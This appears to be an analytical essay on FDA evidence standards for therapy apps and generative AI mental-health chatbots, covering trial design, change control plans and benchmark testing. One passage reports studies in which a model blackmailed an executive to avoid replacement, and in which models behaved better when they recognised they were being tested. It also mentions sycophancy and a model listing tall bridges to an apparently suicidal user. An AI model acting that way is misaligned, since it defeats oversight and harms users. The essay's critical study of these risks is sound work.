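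Blinding is weaker in a trial that compares an app with a sham app than in a pill trial. Someone with depression who spends six weeks memorising shapes may well suspect that they have the sham, while someone receiving lessons on negative thoughts has good reason to think they have the real treatment. In the Rejoyn trial, an independent interviewer scored the main outcome without knowing which app the participant had used. This protects the score from the interviewer's hopes, but the patient's hopes can still affect it because the interviewer relies on what the patient reports. Rejoyn's advantage was clearer on the patients' own questionnaire (p=0.0029) than in the interviewer's scores. Partial unblinding could produce that pattern, but so could a real benefit that the questionnaire detects better.

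The best check would be to ask participants at the end which app they thought they had received. None of the summaries reports this check. Motivista's summary cites heavy use of the control app as support for its being believable. This is reasonable but indirect, since people may keep opening an app because the study reminds them to.

A sham app can also have some benefit of its own. Motivista's control app asked people with schizophrenia to complete lessons or check-ins every day. That routine may help someone who has lost motivation a little, in which case the trial would underestimate Motivista's benefit over having no app. The larger Somryst trial risked overestimating the benefit instead. Its control website covered topics such as nutrition and physical activity but not sleep, so people who had joined to treat their insomnia could probably guess that it wasn't the treatment. No single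 comparison can establish both whether the therapeutic content works and whether patients are better off with the app than without it.

A trial with an obviously imperfect sham control is still more informative than a trial with none. In a small pilot of EndeavorRx with autistic children who also had ADHD, half of the children given the control game said it had improved their attention, and half of the parents in that group agreed.

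### Relying on an earlier product

reSET's authorisation created the device type that now covers Somryst, Rejoyn and Motivista, the "computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders" (21 CFR 882.5801). Its special controls require clinical data that do two things. They have to describe a validated model of behavioural therapy for the disorder, and they have to validate that model "as implemented by the device". It isn't enough for a company to point out that cognitive behavioural therapy works when a therapist delivers it.

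The maker also has to document the software in detail, analyse its hazards and show that it carries out the therapy model correctly. The label must warn against standalone use and state that the product is not a substitute for medication. It must also include illustrated instructions and a list of compatible devices. Doctors must receive a summary of the clinical testing.

Later products reached the market through 510(k) review by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an earlier one. Somryst and Rejoyn, which is for depression, both relied on reSET, which is for addiction. Motivista, which is for schizophrenia, relied on Rejoyn. Each time, the makers argued that the intended use was still computerised therapy for a psychiatric disorder and that only the disorder had changed.

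The comparison table in Motivista's summary gives the mechanism of both Rejoyn and Motivista as "Computerized Behavioral Therapy", a description general enough to fit almost any therapy app. Rejoyn provides 18 face-memory exercises and 18 brief lessons over six weeks. Motivista provides 44 lessons and 17 goals over sixteen weeks, including training in social skills. Rejoyn's modest effect on depression is not enough to infer that Motivista helps people with schizophrenia.

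The FDA did not make that inference. The special controls require clinical data for each product, so Motivista needed its own trial, and the evidence that it works comes from that trial. "Substantially equivalent" here mostly means that the product belongs to a known type and can be regulated under the same controls. Every product in the table had a randomised trial, which partly answers Diana Zuckerman's objection that 510(k) review is unsuitable for therapy software. But the regulation requires only "clinical data" and does not mention randomisation, a minimum effect or a sham, so much depends on what the agency's reviewers insist on in each case.

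Relying on an earlier product can also let small differences add up. reSET has a dashboard that shows clinicians a patient's cravings, drug use and progress. Rejoyn has no dashboard and, according to its labelling, does not monitor symptoms and can't warn the prescriber. The summary nevertheless concludes that the differences raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. That is debatable because some of the depressed people who use Rejoyn may become suicidal, although it is authorised only as an addition to a clinician's care.

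An outcome measure accepted for one product can also be used to authorise later ones. EndeavorRx belongs to a separate device type (21 CFR 882.5803). The FDA accepted the TOVA, an attention test, as a validated measure for this first product, then authorised its extension to ages 8 to 17 on the same test, according to Innolitics. The FDA also used the test to authorise Prismira, a product for adults that Innolitics lists as cleared in June 2025, again with a warning that typical symptoms may not improve. Using the same measure makes products easier to compare, but it gives companies little reason to find out whether attention improves away from the screen.

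Motivista's summary also extrapolates across age groups. The app is authorised from age 18, but only four people in its trial were between 18 and 21. The summary argues that schizophrenia has the same course and underlying biology in these young adults as in older ones, and that they respond similarly to existing treatments. That may be right, but four participants provide very little evidence for it.

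### Whether the evidence was too thin

Michael Abrams of Public Citizen told the November 2025 hearing that the FDA had already cleared digital devices on limited evidence. According to the FDA's minutes, he wanted rigorous trials for any AI therapy tool. His criticism of those clearances is fair for Rejoyn, whose trial narrowly missed its primary endpoint and found a small effect, and for EndeavorRx as a treatment for children's everyday difficulties. It is much less fair for Somryst, which had two trials, large benefits and a year of follow-up.

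In its decision summaries, the FDA appears to accept a modest benefit if the risks are low and the alternatives poor. For reSET, it reasoned that any abstinence is beneficial in people with a substance use disorder, that existing treatments often fail, and that patients who stay in a programme longer give clinicians more chances to help them. For EndeavorRx, it noted that 9.3% of the children who used the game in studies had treatment-related side effects, mainly frustration and headaches, none of them serious.

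This reasoning holds as long as the software supplements other care. If Rejoyn doesn't help a patient, that patient still has a doctor and an antidepressant. The standalone chatbot that the FDA described to its advisers would be used without that other care, so a two-point benefit with an uncertain p-value would be a much weaker basis for authorising it.

Evidence of low risk also has limits. Trials of a few hundred people can detect common side effects but not rare, serious harms. In the Motivista trial, seven participants in the treatment group and four in the control group reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour after the start. The summary correctly calls this a very low incidence in both groups, but the numbers are too small to show whether the app raises the risk, lowers it or has no effect. The trial also excluded many of the people most likely to come to harm, including anyone with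 recent suicidal behaviour, a current episode of depression or a moderate to severe substance use disorder other than tobacco.

### Fixed lessons over a few weeks

Each trial tested a treatment for one condition over four to sixteen weeks, in patients selected to fit it. In practice, patients often have several conditions and may keep using an app for much longer. Only the Somryst trials followed participants for as long as a year.

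The treatments were mostly fixed. reSET has 62 lessons, and patients have to complete the core ones in order. The FDA's database record for Rejoyn shows no authorised plan for future changes. Two products do adjust to their users. EndeavorRx makes its game harder or easier to keep each child near the limit of their ability, and Motivista adapts goals to how well a patient is functioning. Both products already made these adjustments during their trials, within a structure their makers had written.

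Fixed content also let developers apply evidence from one version to another. The reSET trial tested a desktop program, but the FDA accepted its results for the phone app Pear wanted to sell after a side-by-side comparison showed that the content and format were equivalent. Somryst similarly relied on trials of its browser-based predecessor. A chatbot that composes every reply has no complete script to compare, so developers need another way to show that a new version is still the treatment that was tested.

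## Testing conversational systems before release

Without a complete script, nobody can check a therapy chatbot before release the way a reviewer can read through reSET's lessons.

### Why nobody can check every reply

Developers cannot test every conversation a chatbot might have. If a depressed patient had only ten meaningfully different things to say at each turn, there would be 10^20 possible conversations after twenty turns. Real patients have far more options, and the chatbot's partly random choice of words adds further variation. Developers also cannot list everything people will use a chatbot for. Patients will tell one authorised for depression about chest pain, divorce and drinking as well. FDA slides on generative AI give open-ended inputs and outputs as a reason why a product's intended use is hard to define.

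Testers have to work with samples of a chatbot's conversations, so they can only estimate how often it produces a dangerous sentence, whereas they can establish whether fixed content contains one. The estimate holds only for conversations like those in the sample.

A maker can make a conversational system easier to test by leaving less to the language model, because testers can check a fixed protocol much more thoroughly than free conversation. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol, used under a clinician's supervision. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so people evidently disagree about whether such a product counts as generative AI. A fixed protocol would help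 less in therapy, where the conversation is the treatment.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, built by Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth. According to FDA's minutes of the November 2025 hearing, Jacobson said that the team's early models, trained on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then trained Therabot on cognitive behavioural therapy material that experts had written for the purpose.

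Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list that got access after eight weeks. The table gives the average fall in symptom scores, with the Therabot group first.

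| Condition | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | Reported effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.13 against 2.63 | 7.93 against 4.22 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Generalised anxiety | 2.32 against 0.13 | 3.18 against 1.11 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Eating disorder risk | 9.83 against 1.66 | 10.23 against 3.70 | 0.63–0.82 |

By convention, an effect size of 0.8 is large, but Heinz and colleagues derived their effect sizes from odds ratios, which makes them hard to compare with those from other trials. Dividing the 3.5-point difference in depression scores at four weeks by the standard deviation of the changes, about 6.1 points, gives roughly 0.6. That is still larger than Motivista's 0.36, but Motivista was compared with another app.

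Reason cites a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms among Therabot's users, relative to their symptoms before treatment. By week 8, people on the waiting list had improved by more than half as much without any chatbot.

Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. Both results matter because people abandon many mental health apps within days, but neither shows that participants got better.

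The trial also had safeguards that a patient at home would lack. Jacobson told the committee that software flagged possible crises while staff monitored every message in near real time and intervened when needed. Heinz and colleagues report that staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply from Therabot, such as medical advice. Monitoring was the responsible way to run a first trial, but it means that the trial tested a chatbot together with a clinical team and doesn't show what would have happened in those 28 cases without one.

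### Stronger comparisons than a waiting list

Comparing chatbot users with similar people on a waiting list over the same weeks accounts for improvement that would have happened anyway, but it cannot separate the therapy's effect from the effects of attention, hope or the daily prompt to stop and reflect. People who know they are waiting may also put off seeking other help, which would make the chatbot look more effective than it is.

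For a buyer or a regulator, the bigger gap is that a waiting-list comparison doesn't show how a system compares with other options for someone without a therapist, such as a self-help book, an older app or a general-purpose chatbot. Law360 quotes a speaker at the hearing who called comparisons with nothing "a useful starting point" and wanted studies with several comparison groups. John Torous, the committee member who had questioned Slingshot, raised the same concern about wider research on digital mental health tools, much of which relies on waiting lists or inactive controls.

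Two trials from 2025 used active comparisons. Campellone, Flom and colleagues assigned 160 adults to either a generative version of the Woebot chatbot or a rule-based version (*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, 2025). After two weeks, the groups gave similar ratings for satisfaction and for their relationship with the chatbot, and the researchers recorded no serious adverse events. Comparing these versions is the right way to find out what generated text adds, but the trial was short and focused on safety and user experience, not on treating a disorder.

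Spytska (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, compared a chatbot called Friend with human therapists among 104 women in Ukraine who had anxiety disorders. Anxiety fell by 30–35% with the chatbot and by 45–50% with the therapists, depending on the scale. The larger drop with therapists might be expected, since they held three hour-long sessions a week. Because no group went untreated, the trial cannot show how much of the chatbot group's improvement would have happened anyway. A trial needs at least three groups to compare a chatbot with both therapists and no treatment.

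Slingshot's figures for Ash are weaker evidence than any of these trials. Reason reports that 72% of users in a ten-week study felt less lonely and 75% felt more socially supported, with no comparison group for either figure.

Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that no high-quality evidence shows generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. Her claim is defensible if "high-quality" means an active comparison and no clinical team reading the conversations, which are roughly the conditions the hypothetical prescription chatbot would have to meet. By a looser standard, it sounds too harsh coming eight months after the Therabot results.

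### What the FDA's advisers asked for

The committee was most comfortable with the prescription version of the chatbot and asked for more evidence at each step away from it. The table combines the minutes with the shorter summary that FDA published.

| Version of the chatbot | Evidence and safeguards the committee wanted before release |
|---|---|
| Prescribed to adults diagnosed with major depression | A stronger comparison than a waiting list, few exclusions, measures of daily functioning, rates of missed safety events, and early testing under clinicians' oversight |
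| Over the counter, for adults already diagnosed | Mild depression only, results equivalent to supervised use, a reliable check of the diagnosis, and long-term safety data |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, validated ways to rule out other illnesses, extensive randomised trials, and a mechanism to stop or escalate when unsure |
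| The same, for several conditions related to sadness | A very high bar, with several layers of assessment, validated biological or behavioural markers, and long-term research |
| Patients aged 21 and younger | Large, well-controlled trials by specialists, a design suited to each stage of development, and continuous clinical oversight |

Trials of depression treatments often rely on the PHQ-9, a nine-question form about symptoms. The committee also wanted measures of daily functioning, such as working, studying and seeing friends. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist who spoke at the hearing, described patients who had wanted more contact with other people but grew attached to AI tools, which undermined that aim. Such a patient's symptom score could improve even while they saw less of their friends.

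Diagnosis needs a high standard because even a small error rate can produce many wrong diagnoses. If 1,000 sad people download the self-diagnosing version and 200 of them have major depression, a chatbot that classifies 90% of both groups correctly would find 180 of the 200 but also diagnose 80 people who don't have the disorder. Nearly a third of the people it treats for depression would then have something else, perhaps grief or a thyroid problem, and no doctor would be involved.

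The rate of missed safety events is the hardest thing to measure in a trial. If a chatbot misses 1% of suicidal crises, the chance of seeing no miss in *n* crises is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 299. A tester needs about 300 crises, all handled correctly, to be 95% confident that the true rate is under 1%. Therabot's staff intervened for safety reasons 15 times among 106 users. At that rate, a trial would need around 2,000 users to produce 300 crises, and people would have to read every message to find the crises that the software missed.

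Testers can simulate as many patients in crisis as they need. A team from MIT told the committee that it uses simulated personas to test how models handle extreme situations without exposing anyone to harm or using patients' data. It urged the FDA to require developers to let independent researchers run such tests on their models. But simulated patients cover only the kinds of crisis their designers thought of, and may describe them more plainly than a real person who hints, jokes or changes the subject.

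Patricia Arean, formerly a division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, proposed a sequence of trials. Developers would first show that a chatbot can safely affect its intended target, then test its efficacy under human oversight, and include patients with several conditions in the later stages. Experts would check whether the dialogue stays faithful to the therapy. If the chatbot began using a new therapeutic strategy, Arean wanted that strategy tested in a separate trial. A separate trial is sound in principle, but someone would first have to notice the new strategy among thousands of conversations.

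### The FDA's August 2026 proposal

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper proposes grading a generative function's risk on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, ranging from providing information that does not direct anyone, such as a risk score for heart disease, to providing information that points towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second is the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output, ranging from limited to severe.

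In the paper's examples, which Innolitics reproduces, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low on the grid and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, although both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive answer less directive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a conversation can become more directive as it goes on, and that the FDA is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk because patients are less able to judge an answer. Sending too many or too few people to emergency care counts as a harm.

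The prescribed depression chatbot belongs near the top of both axes. "Fully autonomous" describes it better than "action-directing information" because its replies together are the treatment and no clinician reviews them before the patient sees them. This holds even though a single reply, such as a suggestion to write down a negative thought, looks like action-directing information. The grade has to reflect the risk of missing a suicidal crisis, which could be fatal, and not just the limited harm of a poor exercise. If the prescriber read regular reports, the chatbot would move somewhat towards supervised action, though a weekly report would come too late for most crises.

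The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to gathering evidence before release, modelled on how medicine trains and licenses doctors. It starts with benchmarking, a large number of standard tests that involve no patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements: three on safety, four on clinical skill, two on whether performance holds up across repeated runs and groups of patients, and one for systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Testers would examine the finished product, not just the underlying foundation model.

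Several of the ten elements fit the depression chatbot well. Testers would measure how quickly it escalates when a conversation becomes troubling, and check whether it offers false reassurance and whether a manipulative user can push it outside its role. Refusing too often also counts as a failure. None of the ten specifically covers dependence or overuse, which the advisory committee had named as risks.

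Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that makers would set the scoring rules, expert judges and pass marks in advance. Another language model could act as judge if it were independent of both the maker and the model's developer. Scoring thousands of conversations would then be affordable, but models can share blind spots. At another meeting on generative AI, FDA researcher Badano warned of leakage between models when one automated system evaluates another. The danger is greatest if related models play the patient, the therapist and the judge.

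Benchmarking would lead to clinical confirmation, for which the paper suggests five methods in rising order of rigour:

- running the product on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", in which it works alongside real care but nobody sees its outputs
- conversations with trained actors
- having clinicians judge its handling of real cases
- a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial

The FDA would not require a prospective study of every product, but the first two methods cannot test the depression chatbot beyond its first reply. They suit software that gives one answer to one question. The patient in a recorded conversation was answering a therapist, so the recording cannot show how that patient would have answered the chatbot. Actors can respond to the chatbot, and clinicians can judge whether its replies were sensible, but only a prospective study with a fair comparison can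 show that depression lifts.

Covington points out that the paper also leaves out how much evidence each part of the grid would require and how the grid relates to device Classes I to III. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds that the paper does not explain how to specify what a product with varying outputs should do, although pass marks are supposed to follow from that specification. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the proposal is for discussion and sets no expectations for future applications.

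### How makers, clinicians and patient groups responded

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the advice varied widely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and model developers, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but objects that the FDA's paper gives no consistent basis for placing a product on them. The Chamber asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also fears that a small difference in how a maker describes its product would move the product across a boundary in the grid and lead to much heavier requirements, tempting companies to design around the boundary.

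The Chamber argues that a tool's risk depends on what comes between its output and a medical decision, and that use by patients alone does not make it riskier. That is reasonable for an app that prepares questions for a doctor's appointment, but it gives little reassurance about the depression chatbot, where nothing comes between the two.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies prepare FDA applications, welcomes the approach and wants less evidence before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a premarket study tests only one version of a system in one group of patients, and that the cost of the study can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics would profit from building the tests and monitoring systems, but it is right about versions.

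Clinicians were more sceptical in an earlier round of feedback, on the November 2025 hearing. The law firm AGG reviewed all 116 comments, and its *Paranoid Android* reports that clinicians generally opposed AI as a substitute for licensed professionals, arguing that software cannot take on duties such as mandatory reporting of abuse. Some developers favoured both rules scaled to risk and plain disclosures to users. At the hearing itself, Sneha Dave of Generation Patient asked for long-term data on young users. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen wanted autonomous tools kept from children until trials had proved them safe and effective in adults.

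Most of these positions are compatible with a strict version of the FDA's approach. Testing would not resolve the clinicians' objection, though, because a chatbot that scored well would still not be legally responsible for reporting abuse.

### Whether a chatbot can earn a licence

The FDA defends the medical model by arguing that no examiner tests a doctor on every case the doctor might meet, and no one can test an open-ended device that way either. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* reports that Chevon Rariy, a member of the advisory committee, saw an important shift in a similar proposal by Patel and Blumenthal, which the FDA cites. Arean also suggested borrowing from clinician credentialing, by reviewing transcripts and the development team. The analogy explains why a sample of tests may be enough, but it relies on several facts about doctors that may not hold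 for chatbots.

The test has to predict how the candidate system will treat patients. Becker told the committee that language models already outperform physicians on licensing exams, but pointed to work by Maxime Griot suggesting that the scores often reflect skill at taking tests. For *Multiple Choice Questions and Large Language Models* (2024), Griot and colleagues wrote exam questions about an organ that does not exist. Models got around two-thirds right, presumably by picking up clues in the wording.

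People who consult a language model may not benefit from its medical knowledge. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual sources. Users left out details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures. The models date from 2024 and current ones are far more capable, but a model that scores better on exams will not necessarily do better when a patient leaves out the key symptom.

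A system may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This is only a correlation, but in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning included awareness of a test.

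Neither study involved therapy, so they don't show that therapy chatbots behave better when tested. But a scripted suicidal persona may be easy to recognise as a test, and a chatbot that responds more carefully to it than to real patients would score misleadingly well. Testers can reduce this problem by using realistic conversations and checking whether the results match the chatbot's behaviour with real patients under supervision.

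Licensing also assumes that competence in one task carries over to related ones. A doctor who can recognise depression in an exam case can normally recognise it when a patient mentions it in passing. A model, however, can do well on direct questions about suicide and still miss the risk when a user only implies it. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) told models that a user had just lost their job and wanted to know which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. Some models answered by listing bridges.

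The Chamber of Commerce wants tests of specific tasks, with no claim of general "competency". This is a safer way to interpret test scores, and the FDA's ten separate elements already partly reflect it. Jacobson's objection to rules tied to single diagnoses favors broader testing, because patients often have several conditions at once. Both points are valid for a depression chatbot, which needs specific tests on the anxiety, drinking and eating problems that its patients will bring, even if its label mentions only depression.

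Doctors are also accountable for their mistakes, since a licensing board can suspend them and a patient can sue. At the hearing, Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily noted that technology companies have no equivalent of the malpractice system. A fault in a chatbot can also reach all its users at once, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects only one practice.

Finally, licensing relies on the assumption that the person who passed the exam is the one who sees patients. Doctors change gradually, but a chatbot can change overnight when its maker or the company that supplies its foundation model updates it. The FDA suggests repeating the same benchmarks on a modified product. That could reveal lost skills, but it would not show that patients still recover as they did in the trial. If the maker repeated a trial of several months for every update, the results would always lag behind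 the current version.

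## Predetermined change control plans

American device law makes frequent updates slow and expensive. A company whose device went through 510(k) review must file again before making a major change to the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that changes to devices with premarket approval generally require a supplement to the original application.

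These rules suit a device whose maker redesigns it every few years. A company that released a new chatbot every month could have several versions waiting before the FDA finished reviewing the first, and software that learns continuously has no fixed version to submit. AI devices on the market are generally locked, according to *AEGIS*, an October 2026 article on governing adaptive medical AI, but a locked model can still drift.

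The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker submits the plan with the device, listing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without asking again.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019 and authorised the first ones as early as 2020, according to Covington. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis only in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the device statute. The section isn't limited to AI, and in August 2024 the FDA published a separate draft guidance for devices more generally, which staff discussed in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

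FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found little difference between the draft and final versions beyond a broader title, which now covers all AI and not only machine learning. FDA issued another version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on August 18, 2025. It is still in force and keeps the same three-part plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise it for manufacturers in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

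Although the guidance is not binding, the statute requires a device to stay within its intended use as it changes and, if it was cleared through 510(k), to remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The statute also lets the FDA demand performance requirements, labelling and a way of notifying people if the changed device does not work as intended.

### The three parts of a plan

A plan begins with a description of modifications, in which the maker lists each change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device must reach. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often updates will come, whether software or a person will decide to release them, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way or changes may differ between hospitals or even patients. The FDA is willing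 to consider automatic updates, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that makers limit how much these updates can change the device.

Next comes the modification protocol, which covers four things:

- **Data.** The maker explains how it will collect new data and keep the test cases away from the developers. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. A maker that wants to use the same test cases repeatedly has to explain how it will avoid gradually fitting the device to them.
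- **Retraining.** The maker identifies which parts of the software may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift.
- **Performance evaluation.** The maker sets the measures, pass marks and statistical methods in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, because a series of small declines can add up to a large one.
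- **Update procedure.** The maker describes how updates will reach users, how it will revise the labelling and monitor the device, and whether it can return to an earlier version.

The last part is the impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. In a chatbot, for example, a longer memory and a warmer tone might each be harmless but together encourage a patient to depend on it.

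If a change fails its test, the maker has to record the failure and leave the change out. The maker may repeat the test if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Releasing the change anyway, or departing from the agreed method, is a deviation from the plan and generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law. The FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

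The labelling should tell users that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may alter its performance, its inputs or how they use it. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the evidence behind it and the device's current performance. The FDA asks makers whether users will be able to read the new labelling before they install an update, and whether they can refuse it, but requires neither. A patient halfway through treatment for depression could have good reason to refuse, because an update may change how their software therapist talks to them.

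### What a plan can and cannot cover

The FDA names three types of change that may be suitable for a predetermined change control plan: improvements in measured performance after retraining on new data, new or compatible inputs, and some changes in use, such as adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The FDA also gives hypothetical examples to illustrate the limits.

| Device | Change the maker can release under its plan | Change that needs a new submission |
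|---|---|---|
| Alarm software for intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms while detection stays within a set margin | A claim that the retrained model predicts a patient's deterioration before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set minimum | A version that patients use themselves |
| Software recommending ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
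| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs as well |

By the same reasoning, no plan could allow the depression chatbot to move from prescription to over-the-counter sale, or from adults to teenagers. In the skin lesion example, the FDA objects that a version for patients introduces many risks the plan did not account for.

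The intensive care example is harder to apply to a chatbot. In the example, the maker retrains its model to improve detection, as planned, and finds that it can now also predict. The maker needs a new submission because it wants to advertise this ability and the plan has no method for testing it. But a language model's new abilities will affect patients whether or not anyone advertises them. A retrained chatbot might begin interpreting dreams or advising on antidepressant doses, and its maker might not notice.

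Predetermined change control plans have worked for narrower products. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Fibresolve's plan required the new version to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the update could not perform worse than the previous version in subgroups by more than a set margin. The developers could check the software against a diagnosis for every case.

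### An illustrative plan for the depression chatbot

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and no regulator has set them. Suppose the chatbot's maker wants to retrain it twice a year to recognise suicidal crises more reliably. It may release a new version only if the upper 95% confidence limit of the missed-crisis rate is below 3%. If *p* is the share of crises missed in the test and *n* the number of crises tested, the usual approximation gives this condition:

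*p* + 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) < 0.03

With an observed rate of 2%, the second term must be smaller than 0.01, so *n* must be at least 753. The maker therefore needs about 750 crisis cases and can miss at most 15 of them.

The 753 cases are a minimum, because the formula relies on a normal approximation that is too optimistic for rare events. An exact calculation for 15 misses in 753 cases gives an upper limit of about 3.3%. At the same observed rate, the maker would need just over 1,100 cases to bring that limit below 3%. Even with the simpler formula, a version whose true rate is 2% would fail a 753-case test nearly half the time, because it would often miss 16 or more. It would need about 1,700 cases to have an 80% chance of passing.

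The maker could not wait for 750 real crises before every update, because at the rate seen in the Therabot trial, that would take about 5,300 users each time. The test would have to rely on written or simulated crises, and rewording a scenario adds little information. If the 750 cases were 50 scenarios in 15 versions each, and results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.2, they would provide only about as much information as 200 independent cases.

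If another language model judges whether the chatbot missed a crisis, its mistakes also affect the result. A judge that failed to detect one in five missed crises, and made no other errors, would report a miss rate of 2% when the true rate was 2.5%. The 3% limit would in effect become 3.75%. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no thresholds for validating such judges. The article proposes that when an automated judge selects an update, the maker should document an independent clinical evaluation of it. That seems a sensible minimum for a chatbot that treats people without supervision.

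A fixed limit has other weaknesses. If the version already in use missed 1% of crises, a new one could miss twice as many and still pass, so the plan also needs a comparison with the current version. A chatbot could pass by treating every sad remark as an emergency, so the plan needs a limit on false alarms too. The maker could also try many versions until one passed by luck. By the simpler formula, a version with a true miss rate of 3% has roughly a 6% chance of passing a 753-case test. A maker that tested ten such versions, each on fresh cases, would have nearly an even chance of getting at least one through.

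### What the missed-crisis test leaves out

A maker could fix all of these problems and still know only how the chatbot handles crises. Suppose retraining has made the chatbot more comforting. When a patient writes "I am a burden to everyone", the old version invited them to examine the thought, as cognitive behavioural therapy would. The new one replies that they are loved and that their feelings make sense. It detects crises as well as before and patients may prefer it, but it no longer delivers the same treatment.

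The test would not detect sycophancy either, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It also would not detect a patient who talks to the chatbot for three hours a night and stops calling friends, or a fall in recovery since the original trial.

The plan could include some of this. Clinicians who don't know which version they are reading could rate transcripts for how closely they follow the therapy, and simulated patients could keep asking for reassurance to see whether the chatbot always gives it. But each additional test can reject a good update by chance. If a good update has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has a 35% chance of passing them all. To reject fewer good updates, the maker would have to test more cases or loosen the limits.

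Dependence is harder to measure because it develops over weeks or months. A company that releases a new version every month cannot measure it before release, and when monitoring afterwards would have to separate the effects of one version from those of the next.

### How many devices have plans

Few makers have used the option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

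Both counts could be right if most of the plans date from 2024, a year for which Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* describes a sharp rise. But use would then have fallen in 2025, just after the guidance became final, which would be surprising. The studies probably also drew on different lists, since 168 devices is well below the larger study's average of about 265 a year.

According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), Dabek and colleagues call the low use a "missed opportunity" and suspect unidentified barriers. Some of the low use may have a simpler explanation, since a company content with its locked model has no reason to write a plan.

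In 2024, radiology accounted for 15 of the 28 plans, neurology for four and anaesthesiology for three. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes options for planned changes that are typical of imaging: compatibility with new equipment, a retrained or redesigned model, and slight adaptations in use.

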